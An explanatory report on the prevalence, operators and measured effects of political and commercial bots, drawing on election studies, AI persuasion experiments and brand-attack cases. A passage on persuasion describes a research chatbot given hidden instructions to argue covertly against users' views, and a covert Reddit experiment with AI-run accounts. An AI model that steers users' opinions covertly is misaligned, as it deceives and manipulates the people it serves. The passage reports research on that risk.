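- In Venezuela, Forelle, Howard and colleagues (2015), in *Political Bots and the Manipulation of Public Opinion in Venezuela*, found that less than 10% of retweets came from posting tools associated with bots. The most active bots belonged to the radical opposition. Venezuela's bots more often posed as politicians, parties and government agencies than as citizens, and mostly promoted harmless events.
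- During Britain's 2019 general election, the bots that joined the debate in the last few days usually made a single retweet, according to *Brexit and bots* (2021). They would raise a count of bots far more than they would change what anyone read.
- After the 2020 US election, bots made up 2.8% of the accounts that shared video links in Twitter discussions of election fraud, as *Characterizing YouTube and BitChute Content and Mobilizers During U.S. Election Fraud Discussions* (2022) reports. Only 0.26% of the accounts were verified, so most of the sharing came from ordinary unverified accounts.

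### Brazil from 2018 to 2022

Most election studies cover a few weeks, but *Bots, Elections, and Controversies* (Pacheco, 2023) covers four and a half years of tweets about Brazilian politics, from before Jair Bolsonaro's election as president in October 2018 until after Lula da Silva took office in 2023. Diogo Pacheco of the University of Exeter collected 437 million tweets from 13 million accounts and scored the accounts with BotometerLite, a simpler version of Botometer that uses only an account's profile.

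On most days, between 15% and 20% of active accounts scored above 0.5 on Pacheco's bot detector. The average score of tweets rose over the period, and Pacheco concludes that bots were posting more and more. However, the detector dates from 2020 and scores accounts by their profiles, not their behaviour. On some days after the 2022 election it flagged more than half of all accounts, possibly because of a rush of people with new, sparse profiles. Pacheco avoids giving a figure for the number of bots.

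Bal and Pacheco (2025), in *Echoes of Automation*, compared what bots and people did in 315 million tweets from 30 August 2018 to 30 June 2022. They ran most of the analysis three times, with thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for calling an account a bot.

Bots mostly shared or replied to other people's posts. At the two lower thresholds, original tweets were only 5–10% of their output. At the 0.9 threshold, replies rose from about 25% of bots' tweets to nearly 80% after the 2018 election, while the share for humans stayed between 20% and 40%. Bal and Pacheco suggest that operators were using replies to get into conversations and perhaps disrupt them. The 0.9 group is the smallest of the three, though, so one network changing its behavior might have caused the increase.

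Bal and Pacheco measured emotional tone by matching words against a Portuguese dictionary of positive and negative terms. They converted each tweet's raw total, x, to a score between −1 and 1 with the formula S = x / √(x² + 15), so a total of 1 scores 0.25 and a total of 5 scores 0.79. At thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, the bots' daily average tone varied less than people's, which swung with political events. At 0.9, the bots' tone spiked more sharply than people's. Bal and Pacheco took this as a sign of more aggressive bots, but the spikes may be due only to chance, because averages over fewer tweets vary more.

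The comparison of subjects covers only 1 to 31 October 2018, a much shorter period than the rest of the paper, and uses only the 0.5 threshold. The researchers used topic modelling, a method that finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same texts, to produce 20 topics for the bots and 20 for the people. The topics come without names, so the researchers labelled them by hand with suggestions from ChatGPT.

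According to Bal and Pacheco, the bots kept returning to Bolsonaro, often mentioning him alongside words such as "president", "elected" and "campaign". Bots also attacked the rival Workers' Party, stirred up a moral panic about sex education and appealed to God and the nation. Human users discussed Bolsonaro too, but they also talked about several other candidates, how to vote, jobs, ethics and what the election meant to them.

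The five topics the paper prints for each group show less of a contrast. Bolsonaro's name is listed in two of the bots' topics and two of the people's, and one of the bots' topics is about his opponent, Fernando Haddad. The claim therefore rests on the 30 topics the paper doesn't print, and the paper gives no numerical measure of how much narrower the bots were. Even if the contrast holds, it describes accounts with bot-like profiles, which many new users who joined Twitter to cheer for Bolsonaro would also have had. Nothing in the data ties the accounts to his campaign.

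### Romania's annulled election

An online campaign contributed to the annulment of Romania's 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom pollsters had given little chance, led the first round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election, citing undeclared campaign money and the opaque use of digital technology to manipulate voters.

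Two days earlier, the president had released intelligence documents about TikTok, the most important platform for Georgescu's campaign. According to the documents, about 25,000 accounts became very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them had been created in 2016 but had done almost nothing before those two weeks. The documents also said that one account had paid $381,000 within a month to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu, although he had declared no campaign spending.

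This was good evidence of coordination and hidden money, but much weaker evidence of who was in charge. The documents included comparisons with Russian operations in Ukraine and Moldova and a suspicion that a state was involved, but no order or payment that led to Moscow. Later that month, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the tax authority had traced the funding of one influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate. The influencers had described an ideal president without naming anyone, and Georgescu's name filled the comments under their videos. So at least some of the money that helped him was Romanian, and the party that spent it may not have meant to help him.

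*Analyzing Fake Profiles’ Impact on Romania’s Election Crisis*, by Cyabra, a company that sells fake-account detection, classes 16% of the accounts discussing the crisis on X as fake, with a potential reach of 20 million views. It attributes 34% of the engagement on one Georgescu post to fake profiles. These figures don't settle whether bots affected the annulled election, because the analysis covers the dispute after the annulment, and on X rather than TikTok. The potential reach also can't be an estimate of how many Romanians saw the posts, since Romania has about 19 million inhabitants and few of them use X.

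### Counting the story instead of the accounts

Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University have avoided the problem of bot detection by measuring how far a message spreads. They studied Storm-1516, a Russian operation that invents scandals and pays influencers to pass them on. They described the method in an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*.

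The team chose 11 invented stories, spread between 2023 and 2025, about the supposed extravagance of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. In one, his wife spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. "Cartier" was a telltale word for that story because hardly anybody had mentioned it together with Zelensky before, and nobody can tell the story without it. For each story, the researchers measured the share of all X posts mentioning Zelensky that also contained the telltale word, before and after the story appeared. The share started near zero and averaged about 8% in the week after a story's launch.

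The method needs only counts of posts, which researchers can still get from commercial monitoring tools. It includes posts by real people who repeat the story, but also posts by those who mock or refute it. The 11 stories were all well documented, so the average probably leaves out any that went unnoticed. The 8% is the result of the whole operation, in which influencers played a larger part than bots.

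### The US midterms of November 2026

Storm-1516 used the same approach in the midterms. On 20 October, a month-old X account with few followers posted two fake videos making accusations against a Democratic Senate candidate. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) reports that fifteen accounts Linvill identified as bots shared the post at once. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, and other accounts then replied to politicians and journalists with those posts. Alethea, a company that sells monitoring of such threats, counted about 857,000 views for one video within 24 hours.

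In this case, bots made the first few shares of the video, and large accounts then brought it to its audience. The number of views may not show how many people watched. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the views of invented posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates. At the price NATO's researchers paid for views on X in 2025, 857,000 views would cost about €55, but nobody has shown that the operators bought views for this video.

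China's best-known network, Spamouflage, did worse. In late October, Graphika found X accounts that posed as American voters and were probably linked to the network. One had more than 200,000 followers and presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture. Linvill told the Associated Press that there was “no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation” (Tang, 2026, *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X*). He thinks the network is more effective at harassing members of the Chinese diaspora into silence.

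X published two large totals that are hard to interpret. In August it reported a farm of 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Only 200 of them, or 0.1%, had posted in ways that could manipulate the American debate on AI and energy, according to Nitzberg (2026), in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*. Two hundred accounts are poor evidence that opposition to data centres in the United States came from China. On 14 October X announced that it had suspended 13,000 accounts linked to Iran, China and Russia, but Sunil (2026), in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*, notes that X didn't disclose how many belonged to each country.

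#### One in four replies in Georgia

The night before the vote in Georgia's race for governor, WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) reported that as many as one in four replies on X about the race had come from inauthentic accounts.

Cyabra, which sells bot detection, measured this with its own system, and its chief marketing officer explained the findings on television. The figure is a peak from periods that included the week of the debate, so the average was lower. Cyabra also reported that hundreds of accounts showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of each other. These accounts attacked both candidates. The analysis didn't establish who ran them, why, or whether they were in the United States.

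If inauthentic accounts replied ten times as often as genuine ones, about 3% of the accounts could have produced a quarter of the replies. Cyabra's 25% figure also needs correcting for false positives. Assuming its system caught 90% of the inauthentic replies, the true share would be about 19% if it wrongly flagged a tenth of the genuine replies, and about 7% if it wrongly flagged a fifth.

Cyabra's *Midterms 2022 Overview* reports that 6–9% of activity about Georgia's Senate race was inauthentic, compared with 1–3% in the national discussion. These figures cover tweets about the race, while the 2026 figure covers replies at a peak, so the difference between them does not show that the problem tripled in four years. Cyabra's *Inauthentic Activity in the Run-up to Election Day 2026* reports coordinated inauthentic activity in all six competitive races that the company examined, mainly in the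 replies to candidates. False positives alone would produce some apparent coordination in every race, but error is a less likely explanation for the near-simultaneous posting in Georgia.

Other researchers have also found many suspected bots in replies. *BotPercent* (2023), which estimates the share of bots in whole Twitter communities, found more bots in the comments under partisan American news outlets than under centrist ones. However, no independent team appears to have checked the Georgia figure. The closest academic work is a Miami University study of 900,000 tweets about Ohio's races for governor, the Senate and 15 seats in Congress. Lead researcher Philip Arceneaux told the public radio station WYSU (2026) that bots had driven negative tone or the prominence of issues in every comparison the team made. It is hard to tell from tweets alone whether bots drive an angry debate or join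 one that has already started. The study also came out in January 2026, ten months before the vote.

This gap exists partly because several American bodies that did such work no longer exist. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) describes the dismantling of the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda. DiResta has a personal stake in the argument because she helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, which Stanford's Internet Observatory started for the 2020 election. Still, the public record of the 2026 campaign relies heavily on X, a few companies that sell monitoring, and Clemson.

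### Who runs the accounts

States are the best-documented operators, partly because intelligence services and AI companies look for them. Russia has used its own bots, such as the 968 accounts that American authorities searched in 2024, and influencers who may not care who pays them. Its aims can be specific. Linvill thinks its main aim in the American midterms concerns Ukraine, and two senior Democrats in Congress said a classified report showed Russia opposing candidates of either party who had backed Ukraine.

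Governments and parties also use fake accounts at home. JAMnews' *Six-fingered ‘trolls’ working for Georgia’s authorities* (2026) reports that the fact-checking project Myth Detector identified 445 fake Facebook profiles in the country of Georgia that liked government officials' posts in coordination. DFRLab (2026), the Atlantic Council's research group on disinformation, found that both local and foreign actors artificially amplified content there. In Hungary, networks aligned with the Fidesz party were the main spreaders of AI-generated content meant to frighten or anger people before the 2026 election, according to the European Digital Media Observatory's *Four general elections, four information battlegrounds*.

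In Italy, *The role of bot squads in the political propaganda on Twitter* (2019) found groups of bots that each retweeted several politicians from the same camp, and the largest group boosted the right. The retweets show whom the bots supported, but not who ran them. A party, a firm it hired, or an enthusiast with some programming skills might have run such a group.

Hired firms make the question harder because some, like the sellers of Turkish trends, will work for rival parties. Some accounts also switch from one country's politics to another's. In a 2017 paper on the leak of Emmanuel Macron's campaign emails, Ferrara found that some of the bots involved had earlier posted in support of Trump and then gone quiet. He suggested there might be a black market in reusable political bots.

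Other operators want an audience for the advertising revenue it brings. In 2016, journalists traced more than 100 pro-Trump websites to the Macedonian town of Veles, where young people spread the articles on Facebook, often through fake profiles, and made money from the advertising. In November 2025, X began to show which country an account was based in, and several popular accounts that posed as American Trump supporters turned out to be in places such as Nigeria and Bangladesh. X shares advertising revenue with some users, so people with no interest in American politics can earn money from an angry American audience.

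AI has made such characters easier to produce. According to Media Confidential's *Fake Avatars Flooding Social Media* (2026), *The New York Times* found at least 304 TikTok accounts with AI-generated presenters who praised Trump, and Trump reposted content from at least one. Such videos could come from a campaign, a contractor or somebody hoping to sell advertising later. Sometimes one account combines political and commercial motives. One of the three large accounts that spread the fake Senate video in October had publicly asked for paid partnerships.

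## Whether bots change opinions and votes

Counts of posts and views show how far an operation reached, but not whether anyone changed their mind. Researchers would need to know what people believed before and after they saw the posts, and what they would have believed had they not seen them. Nobody can observe what they would have believed, so studies have to estimate it from people who did not see the posts.

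### Why the effect is hard to measure

Comparing people who saw bot posts with people who didn't isn't enough to show whether bots changed votes, because exposure isn't random. Suppose 80% of people with pro-Trump bots in their feeds vote for Trump, compared with 40% of everyone else. The bots may have persuaded nobody, because people who follow conservative accounts see more conservative bots. Surveying the same people twice helps, since researchers can then measure how each person's views changed. But people who follow partisan accounts may change their views for other reasons, such as the news they read.

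A campaign's posts often reach mostly people who already agree with it, so there is little room to persuade them. A committed Republican who sees a thousand pro-Trump posts would probably have voted for Trump without them.

Detecting small effects also requires very large samples. In an evenly divided electorate, a simple experiment with two groups needs about 39,000 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point shift in the vote, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a half-point shift takes about 157,000 in each. Surveying people beforehand reduces these numbers, but most studies of this subject have only a few thousand participants. A study that finds no effect may therefore have missed a one-point shift, which can decide a close election.

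A randomised experiment would solve the problem of selection, but Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, call sending troll-style messages to platform users "highly unethical". Studies of real operations therefore rely on observation.

### Russian posts in 1,496 Twitter feeds

The most thorough study of a real operation examined the Russian Internet Research Agency's activity on Twitter before the 2016 US election. Many of the agency's accounts were sock puppets rather than bots, but they also posed as ordinary Americans.

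*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) used a survey of 1,496 Americans who had agreed to share their Twitter account names. The polling firm YouGov questioned them in three waves between April and the end of October 2016, and asked after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected the roughly 1.2 billion posts made over eight months by the accounts these people followed, and picked out those from accounts that Twitter had identified as Russian.

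About 1% of the respondents, or 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposures to Russian posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of these posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. Most posts reached respondents through retweets by ordinary accounts rather than from Russian accounts they followed.

In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent had about four Russian posts a day in their feed, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median respondent had none. Eady and colleagues also estimate that 32 million Americans had at least one Russian post in their feeds over the eight months. That estimate includes people who had only one such post, so a large figure for reach is little evidence of influence.

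To look for changes in attitudes, the researchers asked respondents for their positions on eight issues, such as a border wall and tariffs on China, on scales from 0 to 100. They also asked about general ideology and where Trump and Clinton stood on each scale. They used the distance between the two candidates to measure perceived polarisation. People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not move towards Trump's positions or come to see the candidates as further apart.

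A result like this can mean that the study was too small to detect an effect, so Eady and colleagues also tested how large an effect their data could rule out. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, they could rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers vary). If changes on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30, they could still have missed a shift of up to six points.

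For votes, the exposure people actually had was estimated to lower support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points compared with no exposure, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78. Eady and colleagues compare the upper end with Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, one of three close states that Clinton would have needed to carry.

That comparison is rough, because a voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, and because the estimate covers only Twitter users, about 21% of American adults. After adjusting for both, a 0.78-point rise among Twitter users would move the overall margin by about a third of a point. If Wisconsin was typical and Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else, that would not have been enough to change the result there.

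#### What the study can't rule out

Eady and colleagues stress that they can't show causation, since people choose whom to follow. They could see which posts were in a person's feed but not which ones the person read. They relied on Twitter's list of Russian accounts, which the company never fully explained. They studied only Twitter posts, so the results don't cover Facebook or the hacking of Democratic emails.

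Another limit is that exposure was concentrated, so the estimates depend heavily on a few people, mostly committed Republicans. The estimates are good evidence of what this campaign did, but weak evidence of how the same posts would affect undecided voters.

The design would also miss effects that spread through the press. American newspapers quoted the agency's invented citizens as real people, and some of their readers had no Russian posts in their feeds and so counted as unexposed in the study. If the articles influenced exposed and unexposed people equally, comparing the two groups would not reveal that influence.

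Distrust is another possible effect. Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked, which could weaken faith in elections. They did not test whether trust in elections changed. News about the campaign could have this effect as much as the posts themselves, so someone could lose trust without ever seeing a Russian account.

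### Contact with Russian accounts in 2017

Bail and colleagues studied 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter at least three times a week. They surveyed these users in October and November 2017 and used data from Twitter to see who had contact with Russian accounts, for example by following one or liking its posts. They measured six outcomes, including feelings about the other party, political ideology and the number of political accounts each person followed. Contact had no significant effect on any of the six.

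About 19% of respondents had interacted with the Russian accounts. Those with the most one-sided networks were the most likely to do so. For those who did, such interactions made up about 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

The main comparison is weak, however, because only 44 people first came into contact with a Russian account between the two surveys. A simple comparison of these 44 people with the 1,106 in the other group has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 0.43 standard deviations, which is very large for a few tweets. A second analysis covered about two years and included 213 people who had been in contact with Russian accounts. This lowers the smallest effect it could detect with the same probability to about 0.21 standard deviations, but the analysis could use only one outcome, a five-point ideology scale.

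Some later evidence does suggest an effect. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* cites a working paper in which Twitter users changed how often they tweeted, and in what tone, after the agency's automated accounts contacted them. That result is only a correlation, and a change in tone isn't necessarily a change in opinion.

Bail and colleagues had also run an experiment in which they paid some of their study's respondents to follow a Twitter bot that showed them messages from leading figures on the other side. They reported in 2018 that such exposure could increase polarisation. A bot in a feed can therefore shift political views, though in this case it pushed people away from the messages. The experiment differed from ordinary use because participants were paid to follow a bot they disagreed with.

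### How persuasive AI is in conversation

The accounts in these studies mostly broadcast messages. Large language models can also argue with one person at a time, and several experiments suggest that they do it well. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a study in *Nature* in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports shifts of 10 points or more among opposition voters in many of the tests in four countries.

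*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed people's ratings, compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

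| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplied. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

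In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a chat. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers. When the researchers recontacted participants in the policy experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

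#### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

These experiments measure what happens once a persuasive conversation starts. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that persuasion has two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both steps by giving 3,160 registered voters in three American states a chatbot for everyday use.

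After four weeks, the researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot. At the end of the eight weeks, each participant in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

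The covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts would have changed the result by 1 and 21 percentage points. The interval around the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so it can't be distinguished from zero, though the more sensitive opinion scale showed a barely significant effect. The headline figure of 3,160 people covers all three groups. Of the 2,566 people who completed the final survey, about 1,150 had used the covert version.

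Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered it, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to the platform. Even then, 40% never encountered it. The message also had little effect on people who did receive it, an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, and those who had more such conversations did not change more. Users in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

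#### What this means for bots in a feed

Neither study tested bots on social media. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have long conversations about policy, which few users would have with a stranger on X. Their limited version of the AI is a closer match, because a bot that poses as a person has to write short messages and wait a plausible time before answering. Under those limits, the AI did about as well as a coached debater. An operator could run thousands of such accounts at once, while each debater cost £30 an hour before bonuses.

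Velez and colleagues' chatbot had to wait for users to raise a suitable subject. A bot on social media doesn't have to wait, because it can reply to any public post, though few people may read the reply. The weak effect of brief mentions is more relevant to social media bots, because the sentences that mentioned basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, about the length of a social media reply.

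The experiments also don't test the main thing a botnet adds, the appearance that many people agree, because each participant talked to one partner. A hundred accounts repeating a weak argument might persuade more people than one account with a strong argument, or readers might find the repetition suspicious.

### Tests on real platforms

Researchers have run some experiments with their own bots on real platforms, but mostly to change behaviour. *Complex Contagions* (2017) describes a network of Twitter bots that got people to use new hashtags. People were much more likely to join in if they saw several accounts using one. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes an experiment in which bots replied to people who had posted racist tweets. Whether those people then posted fewer racist tweets depended on the bot's profile. This behaviour is easier to observe than an opinion, but it doesn't show what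 a person believes.

A more recent experiment had less success. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, gave awards to Reddit users from April 2025 to January 2026, using one account that looked human and another that said it was a bot. Each award came with a short message, such as praise for the recipient's logic. Across 2,442 cases, awards didn't make people post more. Awards that the bot said it had given by lottery seemed to make them post less, but this could be chance, because the researchers did not correct for the many comparisons they made. The experiment avoided politics, and the messages were fixed phrases.

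No published field study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomly exposed people to accounts run by language models in a political debate and then surveyed their opinions. The closest is a covert Reddit experiment, which researchers abandoned after an ethical backlash. Its AI-run accounts argued with people on a forum where users invite others to change their minds, and these users are probably easier to persuade than the average reader.

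Other researchers avoid the ethical problem by building their own network. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes an experiment with 1,265 people in which a language model joined the network and sent personalised messages. The model could make people's beliefs more accurate, but an operator might use the same method to mislead them. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) simulate the population as well, so their work can show how a campaign of coordinated AI agents might operate, but not how people would respond.

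### What people think others believe

Fake accounts could also mislead people about public opinion without changing what those people themselves think. In an experiment described in the University of Passau's *New article published*, Thomas Zerback and Florian Töpfl found that a few astroturfing comments distorted readers' impressions of what the public thought. Of the three kinds of advance warning they tested, only one that refuted the same arguments used in the comments worked, and its effect was short-lived.

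Changing what people think others believe may change their own beliefs. *Comment threads can influence climate change attitudes by altering perceived consensus* (Dolan, 2019) describes a study in which blog comments affected how much agreement readers thought there was about climate change, and through that their own beliefs. *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation* (Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle, 2021) reports that pro-Russian astroturfing comments could persuade people, based on an experiment with 2,353 participants. In models of silence and false consensus, misjudgements of what others believe can build on each other, but neither study tested this.

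In the largest experiment on comments, described in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) paid to show Facebook posts by Color of Change, an American racial justice organisation, to about a million users. Some users saw no comments, while others saw two supportive comments, two opposing comments or one of each. Two opposing comments increased reactions, comments and shares by 43%, from about 20 to 29 per 100,000 users, and clicks on the organisation's link by 15%. Supportive comments had little effect. Most of the extra reactions supported the organisation, perhaps because the criticism prompted its sympathisers to respond.

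In a separate survey experiment, similar opposing comments made people's attitudes less progressive and reduced donations to the organisation by 7.2%. Real users wrote all the comments, but the researchers chose which ones readers saw. A bot operator does much the same by planting comments, and readers would have seen the same text if bots had posted it.

Two planted comments may change the minds of some people who read them, but the effect on a normal Facebook audience would probably be much smaller than in the survey, which paid people to look at the posts. Only about 0.3% of the million users expanded the post, which they had to do to see whether the comments were supportive.

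### Which effects researchers have found

| Possible effect | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation with AI changes opinions | Hackenburg and colleagues; Velez and colleagues | Shown, but most of the effect fades within months |
| A few fake comments change what readers think the public believes | Experiments by Zerback and Töpfl | Shown in experiments, not in ordinary use |
| Opposing comments increase engagement and reduce support | Donati and Song | Engagement shown on Facebook, loss of support in a survey |
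| Bots get people to use a new hashtag | *Complex Contagions* | Shown on Twitter |
| Russian accounts changed Americans' attitudes or votes | Eady and colleagues; Bail and colleagues | Looked for and not found, though small effects remain possible |
| Covert argument by an everyday chatbot changes opinions | Velez and colleagues | Very small effect |
| AI-run accounts in a feed change opinions or votes | No field experiment with an opinion survey | Not tested |
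| A crowd of bots silences people who disagree | Simulations | Not tested on real users |
| Press coverage of fake accounts changes votes or trust in elections | Outside the design of the exposure studies | Not tested |

A platform could test some of the missing cases without sending anyone a false post. When it discovers a network of fake accounts, it could hide them from a random half of its users, then survey both halves about their own opinions and what they think other people believe. It would have to leave the accounts visible to the other half for a few weeks, which raises an ethical problem, although platforms already leave many fake accounts online for longer.

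## Who uses bots against companies, and how

Most buyers of fake engagement seem to be commercial and want to promote themselves. In a brand attack, the buyer instead uses fake accounts in a coordinated campaign against someone else's company or product.

Firms that sell protection against brand attacks tend to describe them as a political technique that has recently spread to business. Cyabra claims in *Brand Disinformation*, a 2024 marketing page, that the private sector had no such worries until recently. In the public relations trade publication PRNEWS, two consultants at the advisory firm APCO start with elections and then write that influence operations are "infecting the commercial space too".

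The dates don't fit this account well. From 2007, a Samsung contractor paid people to post about phones on a Taiwanese forum, years before the Internet Research Agency created its fake American personas. In September 2014, fake accounts disrupted a Philippine phone company's advertising campaign within two days.

### Samsung and Smart

In October 2013, Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission fined Samsung's local subsidiary NT$10 million, about US$340,000. According to the Taipei Times (2013), the public relations company OpenTide Taiwan had hired people to post on the forum Mobile 1 between 2007 and 2012 who did not tell readers they were paid. The writers answered complaints about Samsung's products, introduced new products and compared them with those of competitors such as the Taiwanese phone maker HTC. The commission also fined OpenTide NT$3 million and a subcontractor NT$50,000.

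The evidence about who directed the posts is unusually good. The Register's *Samsung swallows $340k fine for renting trolls to TRASH-TALK HTC phones* (2013) reports that the commission began investigating after a website called TaiwanSamsungLeaks.org published internal Samsung documents. Investigators traced about 200 accounts and the payments from OpenTide to the writers, some of whom admitted taking the money. OpenTide had also sent Samsung weekly and monthly reports on how many articles the writers had posted and what position future articles should take.

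Nothing suggests that software ran the 200 accounts, and the names on them may have been real. The writers hid who was paying them, so this was astroturfing without influence bots. The commission's spokesman said it couldn't call the posts defamatory because HTC had refused to clarify the allegations in them.

The 2014 Twitter attack on the Philippine mobile operator Smart involved bots, but nobody has established who ran them. On 26 September, Smart announced that some prepaid customers would get 30 megabytes of free data a day, and promoted the offer on Twitter with #SmartFREEInternet. A burst of hostile tweets with the hashtags #LieMore and #LieMorePa followed. By the next evening, Smart had stopped most of its Twitter campaign.

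The data team of the Philippine news site Rappler studied a week of tweets with these hashtags and divided the hostile accounts into three groups:

- New accounts with sparse profiles sent far more messages than they received and were probably bots. Most of them were gone by the end of the weekend.
- Fake accounts that somebody had maintained for longer had around 200 followers each, often including one another. Between campaigns they posted text from Wikipedia and stock phrases.
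- Real customers picked up the hashtag after the fake accounts had launched it, and their complaints seemed genuine.

The fake accounts almost never used #SmartFREEInternet. The hashtag would have reached people interested in the offer, but Rappler points out that using it would also have helped it trend for Smart. The accounts instead wrote directly to users who fitted the profile of prepaid customers, many of whom hadn't mentioned the offer. They deleted many of the tweets soon afterwards, as the Turkish trend sellers did.

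Rappler didn't publish a count of the fake accounts or name an operator. The surviving posts from the long-running accounts praised a competing brand, which suggests that a rival or its agency was behind the attack. But an agency can use the same accounts for several clients, so the praise doesn't prove who ordered this attack. Carlo Ople, a blogger connected to an agency that worked for Smart, made the first public accusation, though Rappler then investigated his claims independently.

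### "Black PR" against Chinese carmakers

Chinese carmakers complain of "black PR", or paid smear campaigns, and the government has taken their side. *Crackdown on auto sector's hype machine signals a new era* (Li, 2025) reports that six agencies launched a three-month campaign in September 2025 against practices that they said distorted competition and misled car buyers. By late January 2026, the internet regulator had received 28,000 complaints from carmakers, removed 111,300 posts and other items, and closed or suspended 3,612 accounts, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

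These totals aren't counts of bots. The report mentions fake accounts run from simulated devices, but MLex's *China targets auto-sector online misconduct in social media crackdown* (2026) describes penalties for accounts that attacked the owners of particular brands or stirred up hostility between groups of buyers, which genuine fans also do without payment.

Police in the city of Yantai reported the largest number of accounts in a single case, shutting down more than 8,000. They also arrested 12 people over AI-generated rumours about Xiaomi, Huawei and Li Auto and seized more than 1 million yuan, as Internet Info Agency (2026) reported in March. OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Campaigns Harm Chinese Companies* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes criminal groups that used language models to mass-produce defamatory articles. The seized money shows that somebody profited,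 but not that a rival carmaker paid.

Carmakers hint that rivals are involved without naming them. On state television in January 2026, BYD's head of public relations, Li Yunfei, said that paid trolls often reflect deeper commercial conflicts within the industry, according to ChinaEVHome's *CCTV Uncovers Disinformation and Paid Smear Campaigns in China’s NEV Industry* (2026).

On 13 November 2026, BYD's legal department announced that police had detained three people, two for inventing stories about the company and one for repeatedly insulting it on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. It also said that accounts managed by dozens of content agencies had published concentrated batches of articles about BYD. Some accounts had used AI to write near-identical articles, often presented as refutations of the rumour they were spreading. Phoenix reported in *比亚迪最高悬赏500万元征集黑公关线索 3人被拘多个账号判赔* (2026)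 that BYD is offering 500,000 to 5 million yuan for verified leads on organised smears. The size of the reward suggests BYD doesn't yet know who ordered the articles, if anyone did. Agencies also copy each other because stories about a famous carmaker attract readers.

Some of China's crackdown on online rumours about businesses concerns lies told by individuals rather than networks of fake accounts. In August 2026, the Ministry of Public Security publicised 14 cases. In two of those described in Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026), one man used AI to fake a video of a car crash, and another falsely claimed that a company's real driving video was AI-generated.

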